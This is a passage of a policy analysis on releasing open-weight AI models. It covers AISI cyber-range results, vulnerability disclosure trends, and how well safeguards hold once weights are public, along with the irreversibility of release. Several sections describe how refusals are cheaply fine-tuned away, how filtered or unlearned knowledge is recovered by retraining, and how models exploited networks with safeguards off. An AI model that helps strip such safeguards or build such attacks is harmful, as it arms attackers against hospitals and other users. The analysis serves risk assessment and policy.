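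The same month, UK AISI and CAISI tested another open model, Kimi K3, on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given flaw into a complete working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

AISI has since built harder ranges. The December results cover both kinds of model, and the strongest ones belong to closed models.

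| Simulated network | Model | Weights | Completed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing Life: small company with basic protections, attacker starts inside | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced: attacker starts outside with no password | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 1 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | None |
| Zero Energy: well-secured company, no planted way in | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 0 of 12 |
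| | Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 0 of 12 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | Closed | All 11 that finished |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is the hardest of these networks. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

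AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what the public can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it.

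Open-weight models should be tested with their safeguards off, because an attacker with a private copy could remove them. The Zero Energy results are therefore a fair indication of what criminals would gain if somebody published weights as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra's.

Anyone can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level. It did so even though its developer, Moonshot, had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). AISI ran the model as Moonshot offers it, and the model refused none of the tasks.

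Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, puts the cost of a successful run at about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would pay about $140 per success on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Many small businesses' networks are no better protected than these.

The comparison between the two models is rough. Each made only ten attempts, so three successes and two are practically the same result. Both versions of Doing Life contained a planted route, and no defender responded to alerts. AISI also did not test how well Kimi K3.1 Pro builds attacks from individual flaws, a skill in which Kimi K3 was far behind in July. Kimi K3.1 Pro may match Mythos 5 at moving through a network and still be worse at building attacks.

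### What happened in 2026

The number of published software flaws has risen sharply. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. A separate count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks the main reason for the increase is the use of AI to search for flaws.

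According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, more organisations can now issue the official identifiers, so more flaws get recorded. This explains part of the growth. But the site had counted only 57,883 flaws by the end of August. If the counts are comparable, about 40,000 more followed in the next two and a half months, which is hard to explain by the change in who can issue identifiers.

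VulnCheck says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. This is mildly good news because it suggests that AI has not helped attackers exploit flaws more than it has helped researchers find them. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher who gave the same view in July.

However, a steady share of a much larger total still means more exploited flaws. At 1.4%, the totals imply about 670 in 2025 and about 1,400 in 2026, with weeks of the year left. The 2026 share could still rise, since attackers have had little time to use the flaws published in the autumn. Official lists also miss some attacks. When Baines wrote in December, the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited included none of the OpenEMR flaws, though VulnCheck had seen attackers use eight of them.

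Software flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger listed 37,966 findings in early November, with 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

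That comparison overstates the gap, because nobody outside Anthropic had checked most of the 37,966 candidates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 94% of them. It is fairer to compare the fixes with the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of these, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

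KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products with Anthropic's model and quietly patch. So the true repair rate for commercial software could be much higher. Even checking the reports is a burden for volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

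Anthropic has responded by giving maintainers less time to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait from 90 days after reporting to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers with AI will soon find the same flaws on their own, but when a volunteer misses it, everyone learns about the flaw before a patch exists.

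None of these figures separates attacks that used open-weight models from the rest. A victim can record the attacker's internet address and the malicious files left behind, but these rarely reveal whether a model helped, let alone which one. Only the operators of closed models have logs to search, so misuse of closed models will be easier to document even if criminals use open ones just as much. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no successful attack that used an open model to find flaws, but open models could not then have finished any of AISI's harder ranges. A short list of confirmed cases today would be weak evidence that attackers prefer closed models or do without AI.

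### Whether defenders need the weights

Advocates of open models argue that defenders need their own copies of models as good as the attackers', partly for privacy. To check a bank's network for weaknesses, a model needs details of how the network is connected, and the bank may not want to send those to another company. Having their own copies also makes defenders less dependent on the provider of a closed model, which can change the model, raise its price or withdraw it in the middle of an emergency.

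Cost matters most to small organisations. AISI found in July that, on tasks both models solved every time, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. At those prices, a town council could check more than forty systems with DeepSeek for the cost of checking one with Claude, but an attacker with a small budget would get the same discount.

The alternative to open release is hosted access for vetted defenders. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic merged two programmes for security professionals into three tiers of access in October. Because the strongest models are closed, vetted defenders may get a better tool than any they could download.

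How well hosted access works depends on the kind of defence. When millions of people use the same software, only a few competent teams have to search it for vulnerabilities, and their patches protect everyone who installs them. The makers of a web browser or an operating system are easy to identify, so an AI developer can give them hosted access to a model before anyone else, and they do not need the weights.

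Checking how an organisation has set up its own systems is different, because it has to be done separately for each organisation. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in a test version of its own cloud platform. It found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a similar effort across government. Thousands of hospitals, schools and water companies could benefit from checks like these. Open weights have their clearest advantage here, because a developer could not easily vet all of these organisations and many have confidential systems.

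Even so, AISI had engineers, security staff and cyber specialists to act on what the models found. A clinic with one part-time technician might not have time to fix the problems a model identified. Automatic updates and a responsive supplier would probably help most small organisations more than the weights of a frontier model.

Vetting can exclude legitimate defenders. A volunteer who maintains an important program under a pseudonym may be unable to prove who they are, and a researcher in a country the developer distrusts may never get access. Having several competing providers with published criteria and a way to appeal would reduce these problems but not remove them.

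Releasing the weights helps those excluded defenders, but it also gives every attacker the model on the same day. As with biology, this matters most for the first open model at a new level of ability, because before its release vetted defenders can use a similarly capable model through a service and most attackers cannot.

### What a cyber threshold should measure

Companies' cyber thresholds are mostly based on a model's raw skill. OpenAI, for example, rates a model as Critical if it can build working attacks on many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. Developers can test this before release without knowing which defenders will patch which flaws, and they should keep doing so. But raw skill is weak evidence of how much harm a model would cause once published.

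Suppose a model is equally good at finding flaws in a web browser and in an old hospital scanner. Publishing its weights still puts the scanner at far greater risk. The browser updates itself within a week, so if its maker uses the model for two months before the weights come out, most of the flaws the model can find will be gone. The scanner's maker went out of business years ago, so two months of warning won't help the hospital unless it disconnects or replaces the machine.

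A better threshold would depend first on the model's raw skill at cyberattacks and then on how long its targets stay vulnerable. Worst-case testing would show which kinds of system the model can break into. For each kind, testers would compare the time the model needs to produce a working attack with the time defenders need to write a patch and install it on most machines. The reason to withhold the weights is stronger the longer users would be exposed and the more lives depend on the system. If nobody can patch or isolate a critical system, the decision should depend only on the model's raw skill.

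The data for this are incomplete but obtainable. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that security teams should decide which flaws to patch first by considering which ones attackers use, which machines are exposed and how much damage a break-in would do, as well as severity scores. A release decision requires the same information from hospitals and power companies as well as software firms. The decision should be based on how quickly these organisations patch now, because a developer eager to publish could always predict that they will soon speed up.

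On current evidence, this threshold would distinguish models with the hacking skill of Kimi K3.1 Pro from those as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. Another open model at Kimi's level would add little risk, since attackers already have Kimi and it failed against a well-secured network. An open model at Astra's level would give attackers new capabilities while maintainers have patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. That figure covers open-source projects and isn't direct evidence about hospitals or power grids. Before publishing such a model, a developer should have to show that the systems people's lives depend on get repaired much faster.

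## Whether safeguards survive once weights are public

No developer can yet reliably remove a dangerous ability from a model and be sure that nobody will put it back, though removing biological knowledge has gone better so far than removing hacking skill. If developers could do this, they could release the weights without waiting for hospitals to patch faster or for every supplier to screen its DNA orders. That would settle much of the dispute over open weights, because scientists and start-ups could download the model while attackers would gain very little from it.

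### Why refusals do not last

Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. The knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training. This takes little money or expertise. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. According to Özcan and colleagues, hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release. OpenAI could have expected this, because it had trained away the model's refusals in its own worst-case testing.

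Tse and colleagues point out that a company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model on harmless data. Other models refuse too little to begin with. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when CAISI and its British counterpart tested it in July. Extra safety training, such as Meta gave Muse Spark Open, therefore can't justify publishing a model that would be too dangerous without its refusals.

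### Leaving biology out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether data filtering, which keeps hazardous material out of training, could protect an open-weight model from people who try to retrain it. Most of the researchers worked at AISI or at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models. The tests covered facts about viruses and laboratory methods that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves.

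1. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. About 92% of documents passed this check and needed no further review.
2. A second, much smaller model read flagged documents and judged whether each was really about the sensitive topics or only shared some of their vocabulary. It had learned the difference from about 198,000 labelled examples.
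3. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model saw everything. Another saw none of the flagged documents, which made up 8% to 9% of the total. A third got back the documents that the second check had cleared, but only in the last stage of training.
4. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, so they threw out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

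When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in general knowledge, reading or common-sense reasoning, and the filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers then acted as attackers and trained the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after the initial training. Even training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid those methods, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

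The likely reason is that most safeguards suppress a model's knowledge without removing it. If a model was trained on virology and later trained not to reveal it, a little more training makes that knowledge accessible again. A model whose training data was filtered to exclude virology has to be trained on the subject from the beginning.

Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous text that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models summaries of biology papers, the models did well on questions that the summaries answered. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, made the supplied text much less useful to the models. However, no combination of defences withstood both supplied text and hostile retraining.

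O'Brien and colleagues think this weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right paper could also read it without the model. This applies more to experts than to beginners, who may need the model to explain the paper. Casper and colleagues add that a model that lacks knowledge of a field might be worse at finding the right paper, as human non-experts are, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

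The same weakness means that filtering hinders legitimate scientists less. A vaccine researcher could give a filtered model the papers it needs, so the model can still be useful for virology. If the most dangerous results were available only to approved researchers, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for new pathogen data, those researchers could still give them to a filtered model, while attackers would find it harder to do so.

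The retraining that the models withstood was also small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, or roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run a short attack could easily run a longer one. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since the harmless data and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous data would require rarer expertise. It is unknown how much dangerous data an attacker would need.

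### Later tests and larger models

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their best method removed individual medical words and phrases rather than whole documents. The largest model trained on data filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

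One study found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know. After the same refusal training, a model whose training data had individual medical words filtered out refused medical questions about twice as often as one trained on unfiltered data, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests.

Their results on retraining are less encouraging. Larger models needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to recover the missing knowledge. At the largest size, models trained without whole documents, the approach O'Brien and colleagues had used, withstood only 1.5 times as much retraining as models treated with a leading method after training, compared with 13 times as much when individual words were removed. The two studies used different subjects and measures of recovery, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a developer can't assume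 every filter will last as long as the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) examines an alternative to filtering called knowledge localisation, which tries to confine knowledge of a subject to one part of a model so that the developer can remove that part. Its estimates of how the results change with model size come from four models with 34 million to 254 million parameters.

All these models are tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models might infer dangerous facts from harmless material that a filter leaves in, and Casper and colleagues say no theory predicts when this will happen. They also cite OpenAI's work on gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to tell why some filters fail.

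### Why hacking is harder to remove

Moonshot made the largest public attempt to filter out hacking skill, for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during later training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept the general coding work.

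Moonshot then measured the effect of the cuts with an internal test based on recently published flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to build a working attack. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin reports that its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%. The cuts doubled the model's failure rate but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3.

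This is a weaker test of filtering than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so it kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking. Removing the same material from the start of training might have had a larger effect. The comparison also covers only the model as Moonshot released it, so it does not show how easily someone could restore the lost ability.

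Moonshot said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", in a statement quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It argued that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Like OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3, this comparison leaves out the controls on the closed models. A comparison with other open models is more relevant, but the evidence is mixed. Moonshot reported that the cuts lowered the model's score from above that of DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash (85.7%) to below it. However, the released model still set a new high for open-weight models on AISI's simulated networks.

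Filtering probably works better for virology than for hacking. Dangerous virology depends on particular facts, found in a fairly small number of documents with a distinctive vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge of this kind, and they found that it did not reliably prevent general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Hacking depends much more on general skill. A programmer looking for the mistake that makes a program crash does much the same work as an attacker looking for a way in, so removing everything that teaches this skill would make the model bad at programming.

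Lost hacking skill may also be easier to restore than lost virology skill. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack on a practice system worked, while checking a virology answer may take weeks in a laboratory. Because criminals can make money from hacking, somebody might pay to restore the skill and sell the result.

Filtering also harms legitimate users more in cybersecurity, because any company that writes software wants a model that notices security flaws. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to useful ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes research on the broader question of whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence at all. The lab has a practical interest in the answer because it publishes open-weight models itself.

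### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering requires a developer to train a model from scratch, and a mistake in the filter may not show up until training ends. Unlearning avoids this by trying to remove specific knowledge from a finished model without damaging the rest. Research on tamper resistance tries to make a safeguard so hard to undo that most attackers give up. Some methods simulate an attacker's retraining while the developer trains the safeguard.

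Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone leading unlearning methods within dozens of training steps, and that the best tamper-resistant methods last for several hundred. The longer-lasting methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues also tried mixing false biology into the training data, hoping that a model trained on false information would be harder to retrain than one that lacked the information. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about sensitive biology.

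Published claims have often made these methods look more durable than they are. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, whereas outside testers have overcome even the best defences within several hundred training steps. Part of this gap is a difference in units, because one step can use many examples. At 16 examples per step, as in *Deep Ignorance*, 500 steps would use 8,000 examples. But developers also tend to prepare a defence for a narrow range of attacks, and it can fail against others.

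*Deep Ignorance* warrants similar caution because O'Brien and colleagues tested their own filter. They say a better attack would probably recover more than theirs did. They also published the models, so other researchers can try stronger attacks.

Companies have done even less testing on the models people use. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of hostile fine-tuning before release.

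Safeguards also weaken over time, according to a 2026 argument from the biosecurity field, because undoing them gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, and that the same money buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year. If the cost of retraining a model fell at the combined rate, it would drop 74-fold in three years. A developer who wanted to keep that cost above $10,000 for three years would need a safeguard that cost about $740,000 to undo at the start. If only hardware improved, the figure would be about $27,000.

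Retraining also takes less expertise as AI models get better at programming, because an attacker can leave more of the engineering to them.

These calculations may underestimate how well filtering holds up. They are based on the assumption that computing is the main expense, but cheaper processors will not help much if an attacker mostly needs specialist data. Training methods also improve unevenly, and the improvements may not make retraining cheaper at the same rate. The calculations apply more clearly to safeguards that leave the knowledge in the model, since an attacker needs much less data to recover it.

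### How strong a safeguard has to be

Stopping amateurs, who are numerous, might be enough for a safeguard to justify a release, or the safeguard might also have to stop groups with money and expertise. These aims are hard to separate because an amateur who can't retrain a model can download one that someone else has retrained.

Suppose 1,000 people can undo a safeguard, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of doing so and publishing the result. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is over 99%. If a better safeguard leaves only 20 groups able to undo it, the chance falls to about 10% in the first year but reaches 26% after three years, and the danger would last once a copy was published.

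In the earlier worked example, releasing the model caused $300 billion of expected harm a year and brought $25 billion of benefits. If a safeguard prevented all of the harm until an altered copy appeared, a 10% chance of such a copy would still leave $30 billion of expected harm. The harm would slightly exceed the benefits in the first year, and the balance would worsen each year after that. Removing altered copies from popular hosting sites would reduce the harm somewhat.

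| People the safeguard must stop | What it has to withstand | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Casual users of the original model | Direct requests and simple tricks | Refusals stop some of them |
| Amateurs who look for an altered copy | Retraining by anyone willing to share the result | Refusals fail; filtering may work for biology |
| Funded groups | Long retraining with data made by experts | No method has passed a public test like this |

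Fewer people are likely to undo filtering than refusals, regardless of how much retraining each takes. Many people want a model that never refuses, and most of them have no interest in weapons. When they publish one, they remove its protection against every kind of misuse. Few of them would collect the specialist data needed to restore a model's missing knowledge of pathogens, so a copy with that knowledge restored is less likely to appear. However, scientists might restore it for their own work, as someone did with the Evo model.

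A safeguard also doesn't need to stop everyone. A government that can train its own model gains little from a published one, with or without safeguards. The groups that matter can afford to retrain a published model but could not easily build their own or hire experts as good as the model.

A developer who relies on a safeguard should therefore have outside testers try to defeat it, with a budget and expertise similar to what such a group would have. The altered model should help an attacker no more than the best open model already available, and that should hold even if retraining became much cheaper over the following few years. Testers need the weights, which the developer can provide under controlled conditions during a staged release. For biology, a developer could combine filtering with such a test today, although nobody has shown publicly that a frontier model would pass. For hacking,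 Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that a developer with a dangerous model would have to remove much more than Moonshot did, which might not be possible without making the model worse at programming.

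## How irreversibility should affect the decision

Releasing a model's weights is permanent, which is a reason for care. But this is true of every release of weights, so it can't be a reason never to publish. How much permanence should count depends largely on what the developer could learn by waiting.

### The value of waiting

Economists first worked out how irreversibility should affect decisions by studying land use. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on a natural area when its value is uncertain. People who leave a valley wild this year can still dam it next year, but they can't get the wild valley back once they dam it. If they will soon know more about its value, waiting lets them act on what they learn. Economists call the value of keeping this choice open "option value". It exists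 even for someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about average outcomes.

Model weights have the same asymmetry. As Tse and colleagues point out, a company that keeps a model's weights closed can still release them later, but it can't take them back once they're out.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model would substantially help people make biological weapons. If it would, publishing the weights would cause $300 billion of expected harm a year (the figure from the earlier worked example); otherwise, publishing them would cause none. Either way, open weights would bring $25 billion a year more in benefits than hosted access. The model matters for two years, and the developer will learn from a trial after the first year whether it is dangerous.

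On average, a year of open weights is worth $10 billion (25 − 0.05 × 300), so publishing now is better than never publishing, but waiting is better than both.

| Choice | First year | Second year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish now | $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Wait for the trial, then publish only if the model is safe | $0 | $23.75 billion | $23.75 billion |
| Publish now and recall the model if the trial shows danger (impossible in practice) | $10 billion | $23.75 billion | $33.75 billion |

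The developer that waits loses $10 billion in the first year. In the second year, it has a 95% chance of gaining $25 billion and otherwise publishes nothing. Waiting is the better choice only because the developer can't recall the weights once they are published. If it could, it should publish at once and correct any mistake later.

Waiting also has no value if the developer learns nothing new. In this example, the trial must catch at least 73% of dangerous models for waiting to be the better choice, assuming no false alarms. Real trials may not be that good. Active Site's laboratory trial, for instance, would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. Zhang quotes Anthropic's February 2026 warning that clearly ruling out the next level of danger "may soon be difficult or impossible" with current methods. A developer that delays a release should therefore be able to name the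 result it is waiting for and say how likely the test is to find a problem.

### When waiting loses

If the chance that the model is dangerous is 2% instead of 5%, a year of open weights is worth $19 billion on average. Over the two years, publishing now brings $38 billion and waiting brings $24.5 billion, so the developer should publish now.

The two choices are equally good when the chance is about 4.3%. Above 8.3%, the expected harm exceeds the benefit, so even a developer that ignored irreversibility would not publish. Irreversibility therefore changes the immediate decision only between those two figures. It matters most when a release looks slightly favourable, and it doesn't justify withholding a model that is very probably safe.

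If the consequences last longer, waiting a year for the trial is better over a wider range of probabilities. If they last ten years instead of two, waiting is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.9%, because the developer gives up one year of benefits to avoid as many as ten years of harm.

Competition can make waiting pointless. Suppose a rival will publish an equally capable model in six months, regardless of the trial's result. After that, attackers will have the ability and the public will have the benefits whatever the first developer does. At a 5% chance of danger, publishing now gains about $5 billion over those six months. Waiting a year gains nothing because the trial ends too late to affect the outcome. The earlier example of a rival about to publish led to the opposite conclusion because the first developer in that example already expected its model to do more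 harm than good.

### Lasting costs, leaks and ageing

One objection to waiting is that delay also does permanent damage. Next year's release can't help a patient who dies before a treatment arrives, and a hospital can't get back records that criminals have already copied. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards stopped leading American models from helping. If Z.ai had still been withholding that model, the investigators would have had to use something weaker.

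Such losses belong in the calculation. In the first example, waiting was better by $3.75 billion, so a further lasting loss from waiting would reverse the answer if it exceeded that amount. Because both releasing and waiting can cause lasting losses, a developer has to compare how large and how likely the losses are on each side.

The weights of a closed model can also be stolen. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone steals them at the start of the first year and posts them online. If the model is dangerous, two years of open access cost $600 billion. The risk of theft therefore lowers the expected value of waiting by $1.5 billion (0.05 × 0.05 × $600 billion), but waiting is still the better choice. The chance of theft would have to reach 12.5% to cancel its advantage. Poor security weakens the case for waiting, though the developer can also improve its security.

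Rivals may imitate a closed model without stealing it by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. It is unclear how much this matters. Lambert argues on Interconnects that distillation from American models contributed at most a relatively small amount to Kimi K3. If he is right, rivals catch up mainly through their own research, and keeping weights private does little to stop that. A hosted service that refuses dangerous biology questions also gives imitators less to copy in that field.

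Another objection is that published weights lose relative value as better models appear. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public closed models when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Once another developer publishes a better model, attackers have less reason to use the old one.

In cybersecurity, the harm from a mistaken release is partly temporary, because companies patch the flaws that an old model can find and can use newer models to check their code. Machines that nobody can patch remain vulnerable.

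This is much less true of biology. A model that can help someone make a known virus in 2026 could give the same help in 2036, and the virus would be just as dangerous unless people had better vaccines, masks, ventilation or controls on materials. A better open model would make the old one less important only because it would give attackers even more help.

Weights can become more dangerous after they are released. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, published in June, and every gain came from further training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Someone with similar skill and enough computing power could in principle have improved the published GLM-5.2 in the same way. Pre-release tests therefore measure what attackers can do with today's training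 methods, and those methods will improve.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

A developer may sensibly wait to release a model and still lose the benefit of waiting because a more confident competitor releases its own. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

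The problem arises even if everyone means well. Suppose publishing a model would do more harm than good, and each developer that has such a model has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If ten developers judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 65% (1 − 0.9^10). The outcome depends on the most optimistic developer, who is also the one most likely to have underestimated the danger.

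In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations described the same situation for open weights, where one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous.

Real developers don't judge independently, since they read the same studies and use many of the same tests. That makes the 65% figure too high, but they can also all make the same mistake. Developers also gain customers and attention by releasing models, so they probably err more often towards release.

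Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position share their evidence and give some weight to the group's judgment. If the ten developers in the example voted and released only if a majority agreed, the chance of a harmful release would fall to about 0.015%. Without a vote, a developer can still ask why others with similar models have held back. Their restraint is good evidence of danger if it came from the results of careful tests, but weak evidence if they simply make more money by selling access.

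Deferring to others doesn't always favour caution. If ten governments could each block a beneficial release, the most pessimistic one would decide, so it would have the same reason to defer to the others.

### Using the lag to prepare

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, suggests using delay to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that the first developer to reach an ability needs enormous resources, but the cost then falls and many others can follow. She thinks stopping this spread indefinitely would take increasingly intrusive controls, so she proposes preparing during what she calls adaptation buffers, the periods between when a new ability appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available.

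The buffer idea avoids part of the dispute between non-proliferation and resilience. On this view, dangerous abilities will spread, but developers still have a reason not to hurry, since a longer buffer lets people strengthen more of their defences. How useful the idea is depends on how long the buffer lasts, and the open-closed lag is the best available measure of that.

Raschka measures the lag from the day a public closed model first matched an open model's score to the day the open weights came out. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates, including a general average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on hacking. AISI and CAISI made similar comparisons for GLM-5.2, while Mozilla estimated the lag from the length of tasks that models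 can complete.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, November 2026 | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, Amazon's Ergo (best American open model) at release | 175 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
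| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these figures fall between two and seven months, but the measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so public tests may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

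There is no clear trend either. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking ability fell from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025, and its December results suggest that the gap has stayed about the same since. None of these measurements covers help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities.

A few months is long enough for some defences, such as patching a browser that updates itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a head start for defenders, which ended when GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the dates support their account. Defenders didn't finish the repairs in that time, and maintainers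 were still far behind in November.

Attackers can also exploit the time between a fix's publication and its delivery to users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered.

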